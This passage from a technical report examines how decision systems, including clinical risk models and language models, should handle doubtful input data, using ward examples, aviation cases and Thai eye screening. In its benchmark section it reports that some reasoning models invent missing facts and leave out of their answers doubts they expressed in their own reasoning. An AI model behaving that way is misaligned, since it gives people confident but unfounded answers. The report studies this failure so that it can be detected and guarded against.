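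The 4.4% figure is close to 5% because of how Yasuno chose the limit, so it is not evidence that 4.4% of the descriptions were poor. A second check by a language model accepted all 727 descriptions that passed the first stage, but it did not cover the rejected ones. Rejected cases get the message "No Score due to Low Quality Image", although the length check measures the text, not the image, so a brief, correct description of a small crack in a sharp photograph would get the same message.

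Percentile cutoffs suit a team limited mainly by staff time. A clinic that can review 50 of its 1,000 daily cases may as well choose the 50 with the highest risk. It should still track the error rate among the other 950, because on a day with many bad inputs, the 51st case may be as doubtful as those reviewed.

### What each fallback needs

Withholding a prediction usually passes the case to another process, which may not be safe either. The table lists five possible actions and how the ward could apply each to the missing lactate at 18:00.

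| Action | What it needs to be safe | On the ward at 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Remeasure | time to wait, and a fault that won't recur | a nurse takes new blood, with a deadline for the result |
| Use a model that omits the damaged field | knowledge of which field is damaged, and separate tests of the smaller model | a model fitted to heart rate and pressure alone |
| Use a cautious default | a direction in which errors do less harm | assume a lactate of 6.0 |
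| Refer to a person | someone with the time, the skill and the original data | a doctor examines the patient |
| Stop | a safe way to carry on without the system | staff rely on their routine rounds |

Chow's comparison also applies to any of these actions. For the 585 flagged cases, suppose the penalty for remeasuring is a fifth of the penalty for not answering, and remeasuring corrects 80% of the bad inputs.

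| Action for the flagged cases | Errors | Total cost if an error costs 5 | Total cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 65 | 324 | 1,296 |
| remeasure, then answer | 32 | 275 | 751 |
| withhold | 0 | 585 | 585 |

Remeasuring has the lowest expected loss if an error has a loss of 5, and withholding has the lowest if the loss is 20. The benefit of remeasuring depends on the 80% figure. A heart monitor frozen at 80 beats per minute will show the same reading again, so the nurse should take the pulse by hand.

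To build a model that omits a field, developers have to fit it separately. If lactate is missing, this lets heart rate and pressure carry some of the information that lactate would have added. Deleting the lactate term from the old formula instead gives a risk of 17% at 18:00, the same as entering a "normal" lactate of 1.0. Developers can't prepare a separate model for every gap when there are many inputs. A system with 97 inputs, like eCARTv5, would need 97 models to cover the loss of any one field and another 4,656 to cover the loss of any two.

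The cautious default of 6.0 gives a risk of 60% at 18:00, so the ward pages a doctor. At 8:00, when the other readings were normal, the same default would have given only 12%. Some decisions have no cautious option. For example, a self-driving car that brakes hard at every doubtful image may cause the car behind to hit it.

Referral works as a fallback only if there are enough staff to review cases while an answer is still useful. If each review takes four minutes, the 585 flagged cases will take 39 hours of staff time.

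A system can safely stop only if its task can wait or something else can do it. The 737 MAX can fly without MCAS, but if a runway detector stops during a landing, the pilots must be ready to take over or to climb away and try again.

### Switching back and forth

A quality score that stays close to its threshold can make a system switch repeatedly between its normal and fallback states. With a single threshold of 0.40, scores of 0.41, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.38 cause three switches. Engineers prevent this with *hysteresis*, the use of two thresholds. If the system enters the fallback state below 0.40 and leaves it only above 0.60, the same scores cause one switch.

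Isolated false alarms need a different remedy, which is to wait for two flags in a row before interrupting the system. A check that runs every minute with a false-alarm rate of 5% will interrupt a healthy system about three times an hour. Requiring two consecutive flags reduces this to about once every seven hours, if the flags are independent. It also delays the response to a real fault by one minute, so the system should act on the first flag when the fault makes the prediction meaningless, such as a record from the wrong patient.

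The system can be slower to leave the fallback than to enter it, for example by waiting for ten minutes of good data. But the designer must make sure that it can leave. A system that needs a new lactate result before returning to normal will stay in the fallback all night if nobody orders the test.

### One position and several limits

In aircraft satellite navigation, the same data can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals but can't measure its true error. *Integrity monitoring* therefore calculates a *protection level*, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small probability. The calculation uses the satellites' positions and assumptions about the errors in their signals. With at least five satellites, a receiver can also test whether the signals are consistent, and with six it can usually identify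 and exclude a faulty one.

The receiver compares the protection level, for example 25 metres horizontally and 42 metres vertically, with the *alert limit* that international standards set for each kind of operation.

| Operation | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Can the crew use this position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruising over land | 3,700 m | none | yes |
| approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | none | yes |
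| approach with basic vertical guidance | 40 m | 50 m | yes |
| approach down to about 60 m above the ground | 40 m | 35 m | no |

Even if the true vertical error is only 3 metres, the crew can't use the position for the last approach, because the receiver can't establish that the error is below the 35-metre alert limit. Wrong assumptions behind the protection level are more dangerous, because the protection level can then stay below the alert limit when the true error exceeds it, and the crew get no warning.

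The ward can use the same comparison. If the missing lactate at 18:00 is between 1.0 and 6.0, the risk is between 17% and 60%, which is too wide a range to decide whether to page a doctor. But if the ward makes hourly checks on every patient whose risk is above 10%, this patient should be on the list, because even the lowest estimate is 17%.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness unless doctors catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists around the time of Google's first trials there. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a Google model to check retinal photographs for the disease.

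Beede and colleagues report that under the old procedure, nurses emailed an eye doctor the photographs that looked normal, in batches covering several weeks, and usually received the results one to two weeks later. The model could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes. To protect its accuracy, its designers made it reject photographs below a certain quality. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs in the clinics, where nurses screened dozens of patients an hour and often worked in poor light.

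That rate was not unusual for photographs taken without drops to widen the pupil. *Sensitivity and specificity of automated analysis of single-field non-mydriatic fundus photographs* (2017) found 96.1% of its own photographs acceptable but cites earlier reports of about 70% to 95%. The share of patients affected may have been higher than the share of photographs. If each patient has one photograph of each eye and a fifth of the photographs fail, between 20% and 40% of patients have at least one failure.

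Staff told patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs and were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and the extra appointment was unnecessary. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse described a morning when patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

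A quality limit that protects accuracy addresses only the harm of wrong answers. Chow's rule also includes the harm of not answering, which here could be a lost day's pay and a journey. For some of these patients, a less burdensome fallback might have been to email the rejected photograph to a doctor, as in the old procedure. The doctor might have been able to judge it, and the patient would have had to wait but not travel. At the time, Google's team was considering training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect photographs better.

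A larger trial ran alongside the fieldwork and followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020 (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). As a safeguard, regional specialists also read every photograph. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists detected 84.8%, with almost the same false-alarm rate. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients for eye disease, poor vision or ungradable photographs, so this figure doesn't show how often the model withheld a result. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, lists greater objectivity in deciding which photographs are ungradable among the benefits the trial did not prove.

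Later projects tried to get better photographs so that fewer would be rejected. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* describes work on a tool for house-to-house screening in India that helps the camera operator get a usable photograph while the patient is still there. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* advises developers to train on data of the quality that clinics produce, test in real clinics and keep monitoring after launch. Google later reported a total of more than 600,000 screenings and licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand. That total is evidence of wide use, but it doesn't show that fewer patients go home without a result.

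### Who goes without an answer

An overall coverage figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a screening programme sees 900 patients in city clinics, where the model answers 95% of cases, and 100 in villages, where it answers 45%. The model's overall coverage is 90%.

Differences in equipment could produce such a gap. The cameras in Thailand's national screening programme ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a report that handheld cameras, used without widening the pupil, reduce the share of gradable photographs by about 20%. Field workers in poorer countries often have to take photographs this way, so the patients with the least access to a specialist may be the most likely to need one because their photographs can't be graded. Lowering the quality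 limit for these patients would give them more answers but also more wrong ones, a trade-off that better lighting or a better camera would avoid.

Gaps can also come from the training data. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, discuss a model that predicts the course of breast cancer and was trained only on women, who get the disease about 100 times as often as men. A hospital could delay the model until it works equally well for men, use it for everyone despite the risk to men, or use it for women and send men to a clinician. Delay would deprive women of a useful prediction without helping any man. Goetz's team regard selective use as a possible interim solution but do not recommend it. They add that the excluded patients should see an expert so that their standard of care is equivalent, but a patient in Thailand who couldn't travel to another clinic did not receive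 such care.

Goetz and colleagues also warn that the method for deciding when to withhold can fail on the same people as the model. A group that is rare in the training data may then have high coverage and a high error rate, because the system answers cases it should have passed on. Equal coverage therefore does not show that a system treats groups equally well. A hospital also needs to know the error rate among answered cases for each group, and how many of the patients it referred were seen.

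## What a recommendation may still say when its data are doubtful

When some input data are doubtful, a system can give a weaker answer that may still be useful, instead of no answer. On the constructed ward, a ten-hour-old lactate result puts the patient's current risk in doubt but doesn't affect whether the blood pressure is low. The system can keep the claim about blood pressure and change the claim about current risk. Each claim should be no stronger than the inputs it depends on can support.

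To apply the principle, a designer lists the inputs behind each claim in a message. Suppose the blood pressure reading is sound but the lactate result is old. The message can still include "Blood pressure is 90", which uses only the pressure reading, and "Lactate was 2.0 at 8:00", which gives the time. It can no longer include "Risk is 17%", because that figure was calculated as if the old lactate were current. "Risk is below the action line" uses the same lactate, but the message may still include it if no plausible current value would push the risk over the line.

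### Recomputing the risk over every plausible value

Suppose the ward has a second action line at 20%, above which a doctor must see the patient within an hour. Patients A and B both had a lactate of 2.0 ten hours ago. In the hospital's records, 99% of patients with that result had a lactate between 1.0 and 4.0 ten hours later. The program runs the model across that range instead of only at 2.0.

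| Patient | Heart rate | Systolic pressure | Risk with the old lactate | Risk for a lactate of 1.0 to 4.0 | Lactate at which the risk reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 116 | 4% | 3% to 8% | 6.6 |
| B | 117 | 90 | 17% | 12% to 31% | 2.5 |

Both patients are below the action line on the old lactate result. Patient A stays below it throughout the range, so the system may still report "below the action line". Patient B could be on either side, so the system may report only that it cannot classify the patient until somebody repeats the test.

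Two runs per patient are enough here because the risk in this model always rises with lactate. In a model built from decision trees, the risk can peak in the middle of the range, so the program has to try many values.

When several inputs are doubtful, their effects on the risk need to be calculated together. Suppose patient A's heart rate could be anywhere from 80 to 110 and the blood pressure anywhere from 100 to 130. If only one of the three doubtful values is wrong, the risk is still 8% or less. If all three are at their worst, the risk is 21%, and the claim is no longer true.

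The range also has to suit the patient. For the patient in the original example, whose lactate rose to 6.0, a range of 1.0 to 4.0 would give a risk of 17% to 40%, below the paging limit of 50%, although the true figure was 60%. Patients whose other readings have worsened since the blood sample need a wider range, taken from the records of similar patients. Even those records may be unrepresentative, because staff mostly repeat the test in patients they are worried about.

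This calculation covers only doubt about the input. The model can still be wrong about a patient whose lactate is correct.

### From the warning to the permitted message

The next table lists what the system may report for each of six kinds of warning. The examples use patients and faults from earlier in the report.

| Warning | Permitted output | Acceptable message | Unacceptable message |
|---|---|---|---|
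| The phone number is missing, and the model does not use it | unchanged | "Risk 4%, below the action line." | "All patient data complete." |
| The lactate is ten hours old | dated | "Lactate was 2.0 at 8:00." | "Lactate is 2.0." |
| The lactate is old, but its plausible range is known | given as a range | "Risk between 3% and 8%, below the action line." | "Risk 4%." |
| The unit of a lactate of 18 is missing | conditional | "Risk 94% if the unit is mmol/L, 3% if it is mg/dL. Confirm the unit." | "Risk 94%." |
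| The heart monitor has frozen | limited to part of the question | "Pressure low, lactate high. Heart rate unreliable: take the pulse by hand." | "Risk 25%, no page needed." |
| The patient is an infant, and the model is for adults | withheld | "No risk estimate: this model is for adults only." | "Risk 28%." |

The same warning can lead to different outputs for different patients. When the lactate result is old, the system reports a range for patient A but withholds the classification for patient B and requests a new test. If a message contains several claims, the system should check each one separately so that one bad field doesn't suppress facts a doctor needs.

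A permitted message also needs an expiry time. "Risk between 3% and 8%" may be correct at 18:00 and wrong by midnight, when the lactate result is 16 hours old and the patient's current level could plausibly lie in a wider range.

### Why lowering the confidence is different

Some systems keep the original recommendation but give it a lower confidence score. *Concordance of a decision algorithm and multidisciplinary team meetings* (Ng, Oehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned trial of ADBoard, a program that recommends treatments for liver tumours at the Charité hospital in Berlin. ADBoard gives a lower confidence score when it bases a recommendation on incomplete information.

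A confidence of 80% has a clear meaning if 80% of past answers with that score were right. If 20 points are subtracted because a lactate result is old, the new score loses that meaning unless somebody measures the accuracy again. Even a measured figure can be wrong for individual patients. Suppose half of the patients with an old lactate resemble patient A, for whom the classification is right 99% of the time, and half resemble patient B, for whom it is right 61% of the time. The average is 80%, which is too low for A and too high for B.

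The figure also doesn't show in which direction the risk estimate may be wrong. Patient B's risk could be 5 points lower than the reported 17% or 14 points higher. A doctor who reads "below the action line, confidence 80%" is still told that patient B is below the line, which the data cannot support.

When ADBoard cannot find a value, it is meant to check whether a recommendation is still possible or the patient needs more tests, which is a better safeguard. It also highlights each value it filled in from the records and links it to the source document, so a doctor can check it. One of the trial's measures is less helpful because it counts a patient's documentation as complete when every required item is either present or "detected as missing". A record can therefore count as complete and still lack the result that decides the treatment.

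### When a prediction interval loses its guarantee

Other systems report an interval, such as "five days in hospital, give or take two". Developers can set the width from past errors. If 90% of past predictions were within two days of the actual stay, an interval of two days either way should contain the actual stay for about 90% of new patients. As with the conformal *p*-values described earlier, this holds only if the new patients are exchangeable with the past ones.

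A bad input can break that condition without changing the width of the interval. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a frozen sensor makes the prediction 2.5 days too short. The interval then contains the true value for only 34% of the affected patients. If 2% of patients are affected, the share across all patients falls from 90% to about 89%, a drop that routine monitoring could easily miss.

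If the past cases contained the same faults in the same proportion, the 90% guarantee would still hold on average over all patients, though not for those with a frozen sensor. A team can set a separate, wider interval from past cases that had the same warning, if it has enough such cases and new faults resemble the old ones.

The program can also use the sensitivity calculation to correct the interval. It computes an interval for every plausible value of the doubtful input and reports the lowest and highest limits. If the plausible range misses the true input 1% of the time, and an interval based on the true input misses the outcome 10% of the time, the combined interval misses the outcome at most 11% of the time. The combined interval is wider, and may be too wide to settle the decision.

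### Guidance that came and went on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the unreliable data, as its designers intended. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. BEA's *Final Report* (2012), a presentation by the French accident investigators, lists what followed, including control inputs that destabilised the flight path and the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure.

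That procedure called for the crew to switch off the flight directors, bars on the pilots' displays that show how to steer along a chosen path, but the crew left them on. The bars disappeared when the measured speeds disagreed, and the computers restored them whenever two of the three speeds agreed. This happened several times. Two iced-up probes can give the same wrong speed, a danger Europe's aviation regulator warned of in December 2010, during the investigation. The bars also returned in different modes, and at times they indicated a climb when the aircraft was close to a stall.

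The flight recorder did not store what the flight director bars displayed, so investigators had to reconstruct it, as AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) explains. They could work out what the bars probably displayed, but not whether the pilot was following them, so the headline goes further than the reconstruction supports.

Removing the bars was a sound response to doubtful speeds, but restoring them required too little evidence. The investigators recommended a review of this logic, including whether pilots should have to switch the bars back on themselves. Similarly, when a heart monitor's reading starts varying again after a freeze, the ward could withhold the full risk estimate until a nurse has compared the reading with a pulse taken by hand.

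The stall warning on the same flight shows that silently withholding an output can be dangerous. The computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning could not sound. As the stall worsened, the measured speeds fell below this limit and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning returned. Silence could therefore mean either "no stall" or "no valid data". A ward screen has the same problem if it leaves the risk box blank both for healthy patients and for those it cannot assess.

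### What reporting guidelines and the law require

Two international guidelines from 2020 recommend that medical researchers explain how they handle bad inputs. SPIRIT-AI covers plans for clinical trials of AI, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of their results.

*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI. Under item 11a(iii), researchers should specify how they will assess and handle poor or unavailable input data. According to the explanation, the plan should also give a minimum standard for the data and describe what happens when the data fall short, including any change to the patient's care. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) is the companion guideline. Under its item 5(iii),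 researchers should report how they handled such data and, according to the explanation, how much data was missing.

At the meeting that settled the guidelines, an item needed 80% of the votes to be included. The SPIRIT-AI item first got 73% and the CONSORT-AI item 77%. After the group reworded them, each got 97%.

The guidelines call for a description but set no standard. A trial team could comply by explaining that its program replaces every missing lactate value with 1.0 and displays the risk as usual. Under another SPIRIT-AI item, researchers may exclude patients whose data are too poor if they state the criteria in advance. Results from such a trial apply only to patients with usable data, so a hospital also needs to know how many patients the team excluded.

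Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to supply instructions for use. These must describe foreseeable circumstances that can affect accuracy and, where appropriate, give specifications for the input data. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system and controls its input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Neither article sets a maximum age for an input value or specifies how a recommendation should change when an input fails a check.

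These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### A trial with an "incomplete data advisory"

*Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, August 2026) is a protocol that shows how a research team can put the SPIRIT-AI item into practice. The team plans to test a system called Smart CABGuard in a study of 800 patients after heart bypass surgery in Kochi, India. The system combines a statistical risk score, a wearable heart monitor, and a language model that talks to patients and explains the risk to staff. Half of the patients will use it, and the team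 will compare how many in each group return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days.

If the most important inputs are missing, such as how well the heart pumps or whether the patient has had a stroke, the program does not estimate them. It issues an "incomplete data advisory", lowers the confidence of the prediction and refers the case to a clinician for review. A poor heart recording triggers a request for another. If a patient misses the daily check-in for more than 48 hours, the system sends reminders, and a nurse phones after 72 hours.

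The protocol also allows staff to use the risk estimates and recommendations only when the inputs meet the quality criteria. This rule fits awkwardly with the lowered confidence, because staff don't need a confidence level for an estimate they aren't allowed to use. Displaying an estimate based on incomplete data also makes staff more likely to use it. A message that names the missing value and omits the estimate would be clearer.

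Salini and colleagues expect to publish results in early 2028. Because patients will get either the whole system or standard care, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the advisory.

### Whether language models notice flawed tables

Smart CABGuard checks inputs with rules. A hospital could instead give a patient's data to a language model and expect it to notice any problems while writing a recommendation. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested this ability with 53 questions about tables of real data, such as the average taxi fare per mile. They damaged up to 10% of the rows in each table, for example by making a ride end before it began, so that a model had to remove or repair those rows to get the right answer. They used five kinds of fault and told the models to look out for all of them.

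The next table shows the share of correct answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which could write and run code.

| Data given to the model | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| undamaged table | 100% | 85% | 98% |
| missing values | 51% | 74% | 38% |
| error codes and placeholders, such as 9999 | 55% | 55% | 42% |
| implausible extreme values | 83% | 65% | 60% |
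| mixed formats | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| contradictions between fields | 41% | 45% | 30% |

o4-mini's perfect score on undamaged tables was a poor guide to its results on damaged ones. Gu and colleagues found that models using code often applied a standard routine, such as deleting every row with a gap, without identifying the fault. That works if the row can't be repaired, but not if the missing value can be calculated from other columns, as body mass index can from height and weight. With code, o4-mini was right in 68% of the cases that required deleting rows and 45% of those that required calculating a value.

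RADAR accepts only the correct final answer. A model that replied "three rides end before they begin, so I cannot give a reliable average" would get no credit, although on a hospital ward such a reply would be much better than a wrong number. The scores therefore measure how well models repair data and may understate how often models detect a fault.

### Whether they decline when information is missing

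*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to give a definite answer when a question has none. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out the missing information also counts as declining. The study tested 20 models on 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions.

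Results varied widely between data sets. Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but on MediQ, a set of medical questions, they almost never declined when they should have. Larger models in the same family did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Training models to reason step by step made the problem worse. Kirichenko's team compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from, and the reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average. Some invented the missing facts. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

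An instruction describing when to decline improved the results without causing many more needless refusals. Another language model classified each reply as declining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A hospital should test the model it plans to use on the kinds of missing data that occur in its own records. On the ward, the program has already checked the time of the blood sample, so the model doesn't need to detect that the lactate result is old. It only has to keep the program's warning in its text.

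Neither RADAR nor AbstentionBench tests whether a model's final text keeps a warning it was given. A hospital could test this by giving the model several hundred cases, each with a warning, and counting how often the final text keeps, weakens, drops or contradicts it. Changing "do not classify until the lactate is repeated" to "lactate may be slightly out of date" would count as weakening. Even if the model kept the warning in all 300 of 300 cases, the true loss rate could be as high as 1%, or ten lost warnings a day in a hospital that sends 1,000 such messages daily.

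### Enforcing the permitted claims with a program

A hospital can avoid relying on the language model to keep the warning by having an ordinary program decide what the message may claim. For patient B, the process could work like this:

1. The input checks record that the lactate is ten hours old.
2. The program recomputes the risk, gets 12% to 31% and finds that the range crosses the 20% line.
3. It looks up the permitted output and creates a list of approved facts: heart rate 117, pressure 90, lactate 2.0 at 8:00, and no classification until somebody repeats the lactate.
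4. The language model receives only this list. It never receives the 17%, so it cannot copy that figure into the text.
5. The program prints the warning itself, in fixed words, above the model's explanation.
6. A final check compares every number and time in the explanation with the approved list. If anything differs, the screen shows only the fixed warning and the approved facts.

Smart CABGuard uses part of this approach. Its risk formula and input checks are separate from the language model, and the model's output must follow a set format. Salini and colleagues also fix the model's settings to make its behaviour deterministic, but they chose a temperature of 0.2, at which a model's word choice is still partly random. The same patient data could therefore produce different explanations, so a warning that appeared in testing might be absent on the ward.

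The final check finds wrong numbers well but often misses misleading wording. "The patient seems comfortable for now" contains no number and would pass, although nothing on the approved list supports it. A list of banned words such as "stable" would catch some of these sentences, and a second language model might catch more, but both can miss a new phrasing. For urgent decisions, the hospital can restrict the language model to choosing from approved sentences, or not use it.

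The program also applies its rules when they contain mistakes. For example, if the age check uses the lactate's arrival time instead of its event time, the program may approve "Risk 17%, below the action line" for patient B and print it without a warning.

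## How people respond to data-quality warnings

A correct, well-worded warning can have no effect if the reader misunderstands it, ignores it or has no time to act on it. Researchers have studied this with *data-quality labels*, which are ratings of accuracy or reliability placed beside the data people use to make a decision. Many participants were students, and a common task was to choose an apartment from a list with unreliable commuting times.

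### One unreliable column

Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer (1999), in *The impact of data quality information on decision making*, gave participants no data-quality label, a two-level label, or a number on a scale. Participants either rejected every option that fell below a minimum on any attribute, or added up weighted scores. When the options clearly differed, the labels changed which one participants preferred, and participants still agreed with one another. Price and Shanks (2011), in *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process*, point out that this experiment was done on paper with only eight options, and that it explained its label only with the word "reliability".

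Shanks (2001), in *The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes*, moved the task to a computer. Undergraduates at the University of Melbourne chose from 100 apartments. Half of the groups saw an accuracy rating from 0 to 100 above each attribute's column, and the rating for commuting time was very low. The program had two versions. The *additive* version ranked the apartments by their total score on the attributes the student selected. The *elimination by attributes* version sorted them by the most important attribute and used the next one only to break ties.

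A constructed example with two apartments shows why the sorting method matters. Each attribute has a score out of 100.

| Apartment | Commuting time | Rent | Rooms | Parking | Total | Total without commuting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 320 | 220 |
| Y | 60 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 270 | 210 |

Apartment X has the higher total with or without commuting time, so a student who compares totals makes the same choice after dropping that column. A student who uses elimination by attributes and sorts first by commuting time chooses X. If the student drops commuting time because of the label and sorts by rent instead, Y comes first.

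Shanks also found that the labels changed choices significantly under elimination by attributes but not under the additive method. Many students wrote that they had ignored commuting time because of its poor data quality. The labels did not significantly change students' confidence in their decisions under either method.

Shanks's finding that labels did not affect how much students agreed with one another is doubtful. The *p*-values printed for agreement are the same as those for confidence, which suggests a copying mistake. For elimination by attributes, the printed test statistic of 4.286 would normally give a *p*-value of about 0.04, not 0.609, so the labels may have affected agreement in that case.

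People who change their choice after seeing a warning do not necessarily choose better. Shanks designed the list so that one apartment was clearly best without labels, but there was no single right answer once students knew the commuting times were unreliable.

Experience seems to affect whether people use data-quality labels. Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou (2003), in *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality*, studied experience and the time available for a decision. Their main result was that use of the labels increased with experience, from novices to professionals. They recommend giving labels to managers who lack experience of the particular subject.

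### Longer decisions and little change in choices

Price and Shanks designed their experiment to favour the labels. They chose a simple task and recruited 62 postgraduate students, 25 of whom had work experience, because earlier studies had linked both conditions to greater use of labels. They also improved the label after interviewing nine people who made data-heavy decisions at work. The new label was a traffic light, red for commuting time and yellow or green for the other columns, with a written explanation. Participants again chose from 100 apartments using one of the two sorting methods.

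| Experiment | Sorting method | Minutes without labels | Minutes with labels | Significant change in choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanks | additive | 6.1 | 9.1 | no |
| Shanks | elimination by attributes | 7.0 | 6.7 | yes |
| Price and Shanks | additive | 4.1 | 6.4 | no |
| Price and Shanks | elimination by attributes | 5.3 | 6.5 | no |

The most popular apartment in each version was the same with and without labels. Decisions took significantly longer with labels only when people used the additive method (*p* = 0.046). This would be weak evidence on its own, since Price and Shanks ran several tests, but Shanks had already found a similar delay.

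People shown data-quality labels may also have agreed less on which apartment to choose. With the additive method, 12 of 15 people chose the most popular apartment without labels and 8 of 16 with them. With elimination by attributes, the share fell from 7 of 14 to 6 of 17, and the number of different apartments chosen rose from three to eight. Neither fall in the share was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the test could easily miss a real effect. For the additive method, the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise in the share to a drop of about 60 percentage points.

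The participants' explanations are better evidence that the labels had little influence. Of the 33 people who saw labels, only two ignored commuting time because the data was of poor quality, and another two because they did not care about it. Of the 29 who used it, one had misunderstood the labels, and the rest said commuting time was too important to leave out. Some expected the errors to be small, and several planned to visit the apartment and check the journey themselves.

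Those reasons are sensible. A commuting time that may be wrong by ten minutes still distinguishes an apartment 15 minutes away from one an hour away. In the additive program, participants could only include the column or drop it. They could not give it less weight, as a weather service can with a suspect thermometer. A red light also didn't show them how large the errors were. Price and Shanks counted a label as used if it changed the group's preferred choice, so their measure would miss a person who kept the doubtful figure but planned to check it.

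### What people said while deciding

To find out why decisions took longer, Price and Shanks asked another 13 people to think aloud while using the additive program. Seven had labels and six did not. Two coders independently reviewed each recording and sorted what the person said and did into three activities.

| Activity | Share of time without labels | Share of time with labels |
|---|---|---|
| working out the task and which attributes to use | 16% | 29% |
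| searching for suitable apartments | 52% | 41% |
| comparing the best ones and choosing | 33% | 29% |

People who saw data-quality labels kept interrupting their search to reconsider which attributes to use. In the middle third of the session, they still spent a quarter of their time defining the problem, compared with less than a tenth for those without labels. Six of the seven still used commuting time, including two who had repeatedly said they shouldn't because it was unreliable.

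The recordings suggest that people noticed the label and thought about it, but did not know what to do with it. With only six or seven people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have changed the averages considerably. Still, the result fits the delay in the larger experiment. Asking people afterwards whether they had used the labels could not have explained that delay.

### Why the experiments disagree

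Price and Shanks consider whether their better label explains why their result differs from the earlier ones, but a clearer label should increase use, and they found lower use. The 1999 and 2003 experiments used the word "reliability" without explaining it, and participants may have interpreted it in different ways. One of the nine people interviewed said she would not trust a label unless she knew how it was calculated.

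The change from numbers to colours may have mattered more than the added explanation. A rating of 20 beside several ratings of 90 suggests how much worse one column is, while a red light shows only that it is in the worst of three groups. This is a guess, because no experiment gave the two labels to otherwise identical groups. Chengalur-Smith's team compared a two-level label with a number, but Price and Shanks describe the result as inconclusive.

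Their other explanation is that commuting time had become more important to people. Participants mentioned petrol prices, traffic and the environment, which Price and Shanks believe had become greater concerns since the earlier experiments. One person they had interviewed suggested that people will use critical information and ignore trivial information whatever its label, so a label can change only how they use moderately important information.

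If that is right, labels may help less in the constructed ward, where lactate is one of only three inputs and a doctor may rely on an old result because there is nothing else to replace it. A label would be more useful if the doctor could order a new test from the same screen. Price and Shanks also suggest that people may take labels more seriously in an emergency room, where a mistake has immediate and serious consequences, than in an experiment where students lose nothing by choosing a bad imaginary apartment.

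### Instructions, training and clearer displays

Shankaranarayanan and Zhu (2014), in *Ensuring Positive Impact of Data Quality Metadata*, tried giving people a method for using data-quality labels. They asked 135 students to rank digital cameras by multiplying each camera's attribute values by fixed weights and adding the results. Each student ranked four cameras on five attributes and seven cameras on eight. The labels showed the accuracy of each weight as a percentage, and students who saw labels also received a method for including those percentages in the calculation.

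The students with labels made significantly different top choices in both tasks, regardless of experience. But no group received the labels without the method, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the instructions. It also measured whether students followed a calculation that changes the ranking, not how they judged for themselves how far to trust the data.

On the harder task, less experienced students agreed less on which camera to pick when they had labels. Among those with less than two years of work experience, the share who picked their group's most popular camera was 76% without labels and 52% with them. Among students who had owned or used no more than one digital camera, it was 84% without labels and 59% with them. More experienced students showed no significant change. However, Shankaranarayanan and Zhu tested the experience groups separately and did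 not test whether agreement fell more among less experienced students than among more experienced ones.

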